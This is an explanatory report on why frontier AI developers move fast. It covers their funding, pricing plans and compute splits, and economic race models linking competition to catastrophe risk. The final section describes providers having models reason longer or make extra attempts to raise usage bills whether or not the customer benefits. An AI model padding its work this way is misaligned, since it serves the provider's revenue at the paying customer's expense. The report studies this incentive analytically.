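# Commercial strategy and incentives to move fast among frontier AI developers

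## What frontier developers sell and how speed competes with safety

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026 there are a handful, nearly all American or Chinese, and they compete for the same customers, investors and engineers. Some also warn that the technology could go badly wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, telling prospective shareholders that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that believes this has a reason to be careful, but it also has to compete with rivals for customers. It is unclear how much faster developers move because of this competition, and how much care they give up as a result.

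### Who the developers are and who pays for them

Private investors funded Anthropic until November 2026, when it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports $141 billion raised and $131 billion on hand, based on the S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before such a sale. The sale and a private placement raised another $107 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026).

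OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still depends on private investors. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the round OpenAI was raising in early November. By 2 December, OpenAI had extended the round, which had a $20 billion target (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*).

Google pays for its Gemini models with revenue from search advertising and its cloud business, and Meta pays for its models with revenue from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. xAI, which makes Grok, now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX and draws on SpaceX's revenue and investors. Among the Chinese laboratories, Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on their large internet businesses, DeepSeek began with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Moonshot has relied on venture capital and on Alibaba. Several Chinese companies publish open-weight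 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

These differences affect the pressure each company feels. Google can lose money on models for years. Anthropic and OpenAI lacked that cushion, and Pejic describes them as having been one bear market away from falling behind. Anthropic's new shareholders cannot do much to hurry it by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated mission of responsible AI development. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board, and the founders hold, through their own company, one share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a company that expects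 to raise more money has to care about that.

The rivals also do business with one another. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Google supplies its own chips to Anthropic under a still larger deal, so it earns money when Anthropic grows, even though Gemini and Claude compete for the same buyers.

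### How a model earns money

The simplest way to sell a model is through an API, which lets a customer's software send it requests. The developer usually bills by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word, for both the text the customer sends and the text the model returns. Revenue therefore rises with use. A law firm that has a model summarise ten contracts a day pays roughly ten times as much as one that summarises a single contract of the same length. Use per customer can also climb quickly once companies hand whole jobs to agents, which work through many steps without a person prompting each one. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst interviewed cites this as a sign that Claude has moved past isolated experiments.

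Subscribers instead pay a fixed monthly fee to use the model up to a limit, so a heavy user costs the developer more than a light one but pays the same. OpenAI built its ChatGPT business this way. Developers also sell company-wide contracts, which may combine a fee per employee with usage charges and promises about privacy and support. One product can be sold in several of these ways. For example, individuals and companies both pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

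Many businesses would rather buy a model from the cloud provider that already hosts their data, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell Claude to their customers and keep a share of the payment. Anthropic books the full payment as revenue and records the cloud provider's share as a selling cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In a hypothetical $100 sale where the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue, while a company that booked only its own share would report $80.

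Advertising is the newest source of revenue for chatbots. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American ChatGPT users in early 2026, and Google places them in AI-written search results. A parent company may also not need the model to earn anything on its own. Pejic points out that Google bundles much of its business AI into its office software and cloud services, so it does not show up as separate spending on models. A better Gemini may pay for itself by keeping people on products that Google already sells.

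### Three uses for the same chips

All of this requires compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides its uses into serving customers, capability research (which makes models more capable) and safety research (which makes them less likely to cause harm). While a chip is being used for one of these, it is not available for the other two.

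Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts from an illustrative split of a developer's compute, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Suppose the developer wants to raise safety research to 15 percent. It can take the ten points from customers, who then get slower service or tighter limits, while capability research continues at the same pace. Or it can keep serving customers as before and take the ten points from capability research. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so cutting capability research from 50 to 40 percent would slow progress by about a tenth. In practice, a developer could take some compute from each.

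A developer can buy more compute over a year or two, and frontier developers are doing so on a huge scale. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments, its contracts to pay for future capacity, at roughly $800 billion. In any given month, however, capacity is close to fixed. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and saying that demand has historically exceeded supply.

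The actual shares of compute are known only roughly. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, internal use and people who use Claude for free. Estimates collected by Gan put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Even less is known about safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate, which covers the week of 13 to 20 July. If research took around 70 percent of Anthropic's compute that week, 6 percent of research compute would be about 4 percent of the total.

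That small number is easy to overinterpret because it covers one week at one company and, as Gan notes, rests on best-effort labels. Some safety work also needs people more than chips. Safety work is hard to label because it can overlap with commercial work. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do damage and also easier to sell. A developer under commercial pressure has good reason to do that kind of safety research anyway, so the pressure most threatens safety work that customers don't notice.

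### Another month of testing

The same conflict arises over when to release a model. Say a developer finishes training a model on 1 March. It can release the model that week, or spend March looking for dangerous behaviour and fixing what it finds. If it waits, it loses a month of sales. If a rival releases something comparable on 20 March, it may also lose customers who would have signed up in the meantime. But by waiting, the developer is more likely to catch a fault before release.

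The developer bears all of the lost sales but only part of the harm if the fault turns out to be serious, because much of that harm would fall on people who never bought anything from it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer has no financial reason to count. Even a monopolist would impose this kind of risk on the public. When there are several developers, each also puts the others' businesses at risk.

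A developer can limit a release by giving the model to a few trusted customers first or by switching off some of its abilities. Either option loses less revenue than holding the model back entirely, but still loses some, since every restriction rules out some uses that customers would pay for.

### Speed of what?

People who argue about the pace of AI often mean different things by it. Some mean the speed of research, or how quickly the best model inside a company improves. Others mean the speed of release, which covers both the wait between finishing a model and selling it and the time between launches. Still others mean how quickly a company adds products and users.

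Slowing the release of AI models is easily confused with slowing the research behind them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slowing "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", meaning research. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, summarised it as a call for companies to slow their rollout of powerful tools, meaning release.

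A company can slow its releases without slowing its research. If it holds a model back for three months, it can still use the model internally, including to build the next one, so the delay shows restraint in releases but may not slow research at all. Product growth is separate from both. Anthropic launched Claude Code publicly in mid-2025, and within six months it had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), according to Futurum Group. Such growth can slow research for a while, because the new users need chips that research could otherwise use.

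Outsiders can see developers' launches, less clearly their users, and very little of their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for research: how much of it AI does itself, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and where the compute goes. No common rule yet limits any of the three speeds for every developer at once. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on how fast they develop.

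### Why they might be going this fast

Many critics blame competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few unconstrained companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and expects the worst. On this account, a developer may prefer that everyone go slower, but if it slows down alone, it loses business and barely reduces the danger. So it cuts testing and moves chips out of safety research, and its rivals do the same. This is racing in the strict sense, which means developing or releasing faster than the companies would choose to if they decided jointly. Economists have built models of such racing, and the companies' own statements are consistent with it. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, beyond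 letting outside evaluators in.

However, a company gives up nothing by endorsing a limit that nobody has imposed, and the company in front could gain from a rule that holds everyone in place. Karpf remarks that Anthropic is currently winning. The companies also have not agreed on who should set the pace. In June 2026 OpenAI argued in a report that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. A day later Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause, and that the company's own research institute would help build the systems for doing so, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

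Others think companies can benefit commercially from being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but describes a "race to the top" that works against it. The mechanism he knows best is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Courts could add to this pressure, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, at least until the damages exceed everything it owns.

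Amodei is not a neutral source. Recruits can also reward only what they can see, which includes a published policy but mostly not an extra month of careful testing. Amodei also admits that the strategy has a problem, because it works best for the company in the lead, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

A third explanation, in which competition matters less, is that AI now does part of the work of building AI. That alone could account for much of the recent acceleration. Amodei dates a drastic speed-up to about the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's part in this work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own measure of how large that part is. Some other motives for moving fast would remain even without a rival company, including the hope of curing diseases and the fear that an authoritarian state will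 develop the technology first.

The competitive explanation for faster AI research is hard to separate from the technical one. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Using AI this way may be what makes research faster, but competition is a good part of why every developer pursues it.

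Still, the explanations lead to different expectations. If racing is the main cause, a limit should achieve a great deal if it applies to all developers but little if it applies to only one. If customers and recruits reward care, a visibly more careful developer should gain business or staff, and others should copy it. If the cause is mostly technical, a company with no competitors would still do research quickly, though it might take longer over its releases.

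## Economic models of why rivals go faster than they would together

Researchers have modelled such races since at least 2013. In each model, a few developers choose how fast or how carefully to work, and each developer's earnings depend on its rivals' choices. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. The developers are racing if they go faster in that equilibrium than they would if they chose together. A model can show what must be true for a race to happen, though modellers disagree about this on some important points. It cannot establish that Anthropic or OpenAI behaves this way.

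### One winner, and one chance to choose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Most later models refer to it.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Each team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, so it values a rival's success as much as its own when e is 0 and no more than a disaster when e is 1.

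Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other side, the team has made its AI more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

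or at complete safety, if that works out above 1. The number of rivals matters because a team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by making its own victory dangerous. Take μ = 2 and the fiercest enmity, e = 1. Two teams take full precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero. Five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk. If the five care half as much about beating one another, the risk falls to 20 percent.

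Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk of disaster rises when teams know each other's capabilities. In the same example with two teams, their formulas give a risk of 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent when everyone's capability is public. The leader can then see how far behind the runner-up is, and it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, so it wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

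Extra teams reduce the risk, however, when skill counts for much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then likely to be a very capable team that has no need to take risks. With μ at 10 and e at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

The result about information also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied races between states and varied how much a small lead matters. They found that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners. Races that a small lead can decide were usually more dangerous, and in Armstrong's race any lead wins. Selling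 AI models has not been much like that so far, since several developers have large businesses at once.

### How many rivals, and with what resources

In Armstrong's model, precautions slow teams down but use up no resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that must split scarce resources between speed and safety, much as a frontier developer has to split its chips. The companies compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Putting resources into speed improves a company's chance of being first. Putting them into safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival.

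When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the risk rises. Past a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

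This gives a less cynical reading of executives who warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on going faster. A company that is racing only because its rivals are could want a common rule for purely commercial reasons, since the rule would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Several policies could change the incentives in the same model. Merging developers would reduce the number of rivals, though Dziuda grants that competition often serves consumers well. Limiting each developer's compute always delays AGI, but its effect on risk depends on how many developers there are. When there are few, a limit could increase the risk, because more compute can let each developer work on safety as well as speed. In a crowded market, extra compute makes catastrophe more likely, so a limit would help. A government project that puts safety first could offer a safer route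 to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. A developer may also gain from committing to go slowly if its rivals believe the commitment, because they respond by slowing too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that these policies can help in some circumstances.

### Does a worse catastrophe slow the race?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers won't hold back, however bad the possible disaster, if it would fall on all of them alike. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first developer to deploy gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and the second gains nothing. Whoever goes first, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000. Going first is then worth 80 − 200, or −120, and going second is worth −200. So each developer would rather go first, even though it expects to lose by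 it. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the two figures become −1,920 and −2,000, and each developer still goes first because the difference is still 80.

Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The region would shrink if the law made whoever deploys pay for the damage, and in a two-developer race it would disappear once the liability reached twice what each developer stands to lose. It would also shrink if the winner had to share its prize, because developers would lose less by coming second. Liability on that scale would be very hard to collect, since a large enough catastrophe might leave no company to pay and no court to order it. Tan responds that the threat of liability would still deter developers beforehand.

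In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from zero (pausing) to one (full speed), can change it at any moment, and see what the other does. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady speed g between zero and one. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the danger can grow with the distance above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

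The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

If the danger is below 0.5, the firms race, because going at full speed together, instead of keeping pace with safety, makes each firm's profits grow 0.5 faster, which outweighs the danger. If they also discount future profits heavily enough, racing gives them the largest total profit they could get. They would then choose it jointly as well, so by the strict definition it isn't racing. An agreement between them would not help, even though the speed may still be terrible for everyone else, because the firms in this model count only their own lost profits.

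When the danger is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may both keep pace with safety or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Each would be better off if both kept pace with safety. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with the danger at 0.9 in which one firm has a small lead. Against a rival that never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it waits for the rival to catch up, and 0.3448 if it races straight away. Racing is therefore the leader's better choice, though the gain is under 2 percent.

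Above 1, the risk is high enough that the leader gains from slowing briefly even if its rival never does, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. This doesn't guarantee safety from every starting point. A leader already far beyond the threshold may still prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would itself be dangerous.

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about what one developer achieves by waiting. Tan assumes the race is already under way and takes the rival's advance as given, so waiting changes who wins but not the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger comes from the most advanced model in existence, so a leader that pauses starts to reduce it at once, and the rival has reason to hold back once it catches up. Either model could be closer to reality. A developer six months ahead of everyone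 can delay more advanced models by about six months if it stops, and what happens after that depends on whether the others also want to stop.

### When rivals can hide their progress

A developer may use its best model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their economic model as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly goes at full speed during the lag builds up a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival notices. If safety advances at half speed (g = 0.5) and the lag is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead and the resulting profits.

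When the danger is low, the firms won't slow to the pace of safety however soon they see each other's progress, and when it is high, they can do so even with a long lag. In between, they hold back only if the lag is short enough, provided the danger never gets too high however far ahead the leader is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working within the company, such as the nonprofit METR, could effectively shorten the lag by revealing progress before deployment.

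*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which stopping is permanent, which raises the stakes of misjudging a rival. If news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, it can be rational for both firms never to stop, and disaster is then certain. Better monitoring removes that outcome but gives each firm a reason to let the other stop first. If each firm has little confidence that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

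This result differs from Armstrong's, in which openness made things worse, because Armstrong's teams choose only once. They can use what they know about rivals to decide how much safety to drop, but they cannot reward restraint or punish a breach. Frontier developers release several models a year and watch one another closely, so they are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms. However, they see each other's launches more clearly than their research, which is where they are tempted to cheat.

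### Putting months on the race

None of these models gives a duration in months, but Gan does, for three developers going through a takeoff. The takeoff begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan puts it at 18 months if the developers go at full speed, with each using half its compute for capability research.

Suppose a developer cuts the share of compute it gives to research. Its progress slows, but by less than one might think, because research speed again follows the square root of compute and each developer's total compute doubles every six months whatever it does. Research capacity at a fixed share therefore doubles every twelve months. Getting through the takeoff requires a fixed amount of accumulated effort, so the effort built up at a lower share x must equal the effort built up at full speed. Setting the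 two equal gives Gan's arrival formula, here with the baseline numbers filled in:

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{50}{x}} \times \left(2^{18/12} - 1\right)$$

T is the number of months the takeoff lasts when a developer gives x percent of its compute to capability research. At full speed, the developer gives 50 percent and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Research capacity doubles every 12 months.

Suppose the developer's research share is halved to 25 percent. Over 18 months capacity grows by a factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.828. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.828, multiplying by the square root of the ratio of the shares (the square root of 2, or 1.414) gives 2.586, and adding 1 gives 3.586. Capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor, so halving the research share delays the developer by only about four months. If compute had stayed constant, the delay would have been more than seven months.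 A rule meant to delay the developer by years would have to reduce its research share by much more than half.

The delay is desirable because a full-speed takeoff, in the baseline, carries a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys every developer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the monthly hazard rate in this scenario rises from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 at the end. A single month at that final rate would carry a risk of about 70 percent. Safety research continues throughout, so developers who reach a given stage later know more and face less danger there.

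Whether developers take an extra month depends on who is deciding. Under a common rule, they count the whole reduction in hazard and take the month if that reduction at least equals the cost of being paid a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent.

A developer on its own makes a different calculation. Because of the hazard externality, it feels only a third of the hazard its speed adds, the part that threatens its own business. It also competes for commercial leadership, a prize worth three times as much as each developer's remaining business. Arriving first doesn't guarantee the prize, but a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. At the margin, each month gained is worth about 2.5 percent in better odds, on top of the 0.25 percent from being paid sooner. And since the developer feels only a third of the hazard, the reduction has to be three times as large,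 about 8.3 percent, before it will accept the month. For N developers Gan writes this hurdle as

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers the first term comes to 0.75 percent and the second to 7.5.

The results below are Gan's, except that the 37 months come from putting Gan's research share into the arrival formula.

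| Who decides, and what they count | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest kept, hazard externality removed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed, hazard externality kept | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

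The common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for leadership alone achieves 63 of those points, or 91 percent, but removing it after the hazard externality accounts for only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. The order matters less for the added time in months, of which the contest explains a little over 70 percent if it is removed first and a little over 60 percent if it is removed second.

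### More developers, open findings and going it alone

With two developers in Gan's model, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research and the takeoff lasts 27.7 months. With four, each puts in the maximum of 95 percent and the takeoff lasts 14.6 months. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that development is faster with more companies, but for a different reason. Their model divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies, while each developer in Gan's model brings its own compute.

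The result depends on how the danger adds up. If each new developer adds its own fixed amount of danger, the competitive pressure to go faster is strongest with three developers, and with more than three each may slow down. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers. The claim that more rivals mean more danger is therefore more robust than the claim that they make each developer go faster.

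Publishing everything would have the opposite effect. If all developers released their capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead. Each one's research would also raise the danger of the model they all share, so each would take the full hazard into account. With both reasons to hurry gone, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. But this condition is very hard to meet. A developer that publishes after three months has a three-month lead, any research it keeps private restarts the race, and foreign rivals can read whatever it publishes. Companies that release open-weight models don't come close to meeting the condition, because they publish a finished model and not each discovery as they make it.

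A developer that slows down alone has a limited effect. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about leading by example, since in their model rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing too. In Gan's model, the response to a small step back depends on the size of the prize. Rivals slow a little if the prize is large compared with the rest of a developer's business, and speed up if it is small. With three developers and a prize three times the size of the remaining business, the two effects exactly cancel, and rivals respond only to a drastic cut.

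Requiring every developer to do more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, but developers offset some of the benefit by moving faster. If each must put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 54 percent, and developers raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent because going fast has become less dangerous. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

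### How much depends on the inputs

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both are judgments about a scenario, not measurements. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes developers choose that share. Being paid sooner and the hazard externality account for 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The calculation would therefore count any other reason to hurry, such as the hope of curing diseases, as a desire to beat rivals.

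Optimism would have the same effect. The model assumes that developers themselves believe the 75 percent figure. If they believe 25 percent instead, the common rule allows more research, and by the arrival formula the takeoff lasts about 48 months instead of 69. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the difference in risk if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second. If the figure is below about 12 percent, developers in the model would put half of their compute into research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates were not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. Still, developers act on their own view of the danger, and a fairly relaxed view would explain much of the speed that Gan attributes to the contest.

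Other changes matter less. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, a common rule stretches it to 84 months, and removing the contest still closes most of the gap in risk. The model can't be calibrated to a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then produces a 50 percent research share. If the contest keeps its original strength in a takeoff that short, developers race even harder. When Gan varied the inputs one at a time, removing the contest first closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap.

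The benefit of delay depends on what people do with the time. If safety research produced no knowledge, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's calibration even a common rule would not slow it. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold likewise keeps rising whatever the firms do. In the paper on compute, Gan notes a contrary result by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that faster development can lower total risk when stagnation is itself unsafe.

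Gan's payoff also leaves out revenue from customers. Because developers earn nothing from the compute that serves customers, they would move all of it into safety research if they could choose their own level, so Gan has to fix that level by hand. Under the common rule, nearly 95 percent of compute goes to customers and adds nothing to the developers' payoff. Their compute also doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, and nobody in the model has to pay for it. Real developers pay for chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect better models. Counting that revenue could slow research by making it more profitable to use chips for customers today. It could also speed up research if customers leave for whichever model is best.

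## What each way of charging rewards, and when buyers pay for safety

How a developer charges customers partly determines how their revenue affects its speed, because the price plan decides whether a better model earns more from existing customers.

### One customer under two price plans

In an invented example, a small accounting firm uses a model to check invoices, and each task costs the developer 20 cents to serve. The developer could charge the firm a subscription of $100 a month or a usage-based price of 50 cents a task. At 200 tasks a month, the developer takes in $100, spends $40 and keeps $60 under either plan. The developer earns more from the subscription if the firm runs fewer tasks than that, and more from usage-based pricing if it runs more.

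| Tasks in the month | Cost of serving them | Profit from the subscription | Profit at 50 cents a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10 | $90 | $15 |
| 200 | $40 | $60 | $60 |
| 600 | $120 | −$20 | $180 |

If n is the number of tasks, F the monthly fee, p the price of a task and c the cost of serving it, the developer's profit is

$$\text{subscription: } F - cn \qquad\qquad \text{usage-based: } (p - c)\,n$$

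The ideal subscriber pays every month and hardly uses the product. The ideal usage-based customer hands over as much work as possible.

Suppose a new model is good enough that the firm goes from 200 tasks a month to 600. At 50 cents a task, the developer's profit triples, so each month that it has this model before its rivals is worth an extra $120 from one customer. On the subscription, the same improvement turns a $60 profit into a $20 loss. If use rises less than that, the developer can still earn more overall by attracting new subscribers, but it may need a lot of them. For example, if it has 100 subscribers and each goes from 200 tasks to 300, profit per subscriber falls from $60 to $40, and it needs 150 subscribers to earn what it did before. Developers can limit the lost profit by capping use or by keeping the best model for a more expensive plan, which makes a subscription more like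 usage-based pricing.

Advertising revenue depends on how many adverts people see, not on how much work the model does. Suppose each advert earns 2 cents. A quick question that costs 1 cent to answer, with one advert beside the answer, makes a profit of 1 cent. If the same person hands over a task that costs 20 cents to run and comes back when it is finished, they might see only two adverts, and the developer would lose 16 cents. A developer that relies on advertising therefore has a reason to keep people chatting, and much less reason to build an agent that completes tasks while the user is away.

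### Which plan rewards being first?

Usage-based pricing gives the most direct reward for having the best model first. Existing customers can send the new model more work the same day, and a rival's customers can move some of their work to it. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, found that customers paid more for models that were clearly better, while hobbyists and people with routine jobs to run used cheaper ones. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so a lead probably matters more there than in most of the market.

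Subscribers are slower to switch to a better model. Many have already paid for the month, and someone who mostly asks for recipes may not notice that another company's model is now better at mathematics. A subscription business therefore gains more from giving people reasons to stay, such as a chatbot that remembers their earlier conversations, and from cutting the cost of each answer than from having the best model. A lead matters most while people are still choosing their first chatbot, because those who sign up then may stay for years. The same is true for a business funded by advertising, which needs people to keep coming back.

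When chips are scarce, the accounting firm's extra 400 tasks take capacity from other customers or from research, whether the firm pays by usage or by subscription. Only usage-based pricing brings in extra revenue from those tasks, which helps to pay for more chips later.

Usage-based pricing also gives developers a commercial reason to make their agents reliable, because long tasks earn the most and an agent can finish them only if it rarely goes wrong. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of its steps gets through a 100-step task without one about 37 percent of the time. If it makes one in 0.1 percent of its steps, that rises to about 90 percent. But more reliable agents may also do more damage if something does go wrong, because they work for longer without anyone watching.

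### Charging for work that nobody needed

A developer can sell more tokens by building a better model. It can also sell more by having the model do more work on each request, whether or not the customer benefits.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider's model can diagnose patients quickly or reason about each case at length. The quick mode is right 70 percent of the time and costs the provider 25 cents, while the long mode is right 90 percent of the time and costs it $1. The provider adds 25 percent to its costs, so it charges about 31 cents or $1.25. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, so after paying, the user is $1.09 better off with the quick mode and 55 cents better off with the long one. But the provider makes 6 cents from the quick mode and 25 cents from the long one, so it chooses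 the long one. It keeps the user because its only rival's best offer would leave the user 38 cents better off.

Competition would help, because if a rival's offer left the user 60 cents better off, the provider would have to go back to the quick mode or lose the sale. In experiments with open-weight models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that this kind of market was up to 19 percent inefficient, on a measure that compares the best possible total benefit with what self-interested providers deliver. Customers who can set the amount of reasoning themselves have some protection.

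In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) tested coding models on 106 programming tasks, with either one attempt or eight at each task. They then worked out whether a profit-seeking supplier would choose one attempt or eight if it charged per attempt, and if it charged a fixed price that brought in the same amount on average. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the supplier would make eight attempts when charging per attempt and one at a fixed price. When the models worked on one task at a time, going from one attempt to eight raised the bill about eightfold but at most doubled the supplier's costs.

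The extra attempts may have been worthwhile. In one run they produced 19 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones. Ignoring waiting time, they were worth making if a correct answer was worth more than about 10 cents plus 42 percent of the cost of a wrong one. If a wrong answer costs $10, a correct one has to be worth at least about $4.31. Usage-based pricing can lead to too much computing on trivial problems, but a fixed price can also lead to too little on valuable ones.

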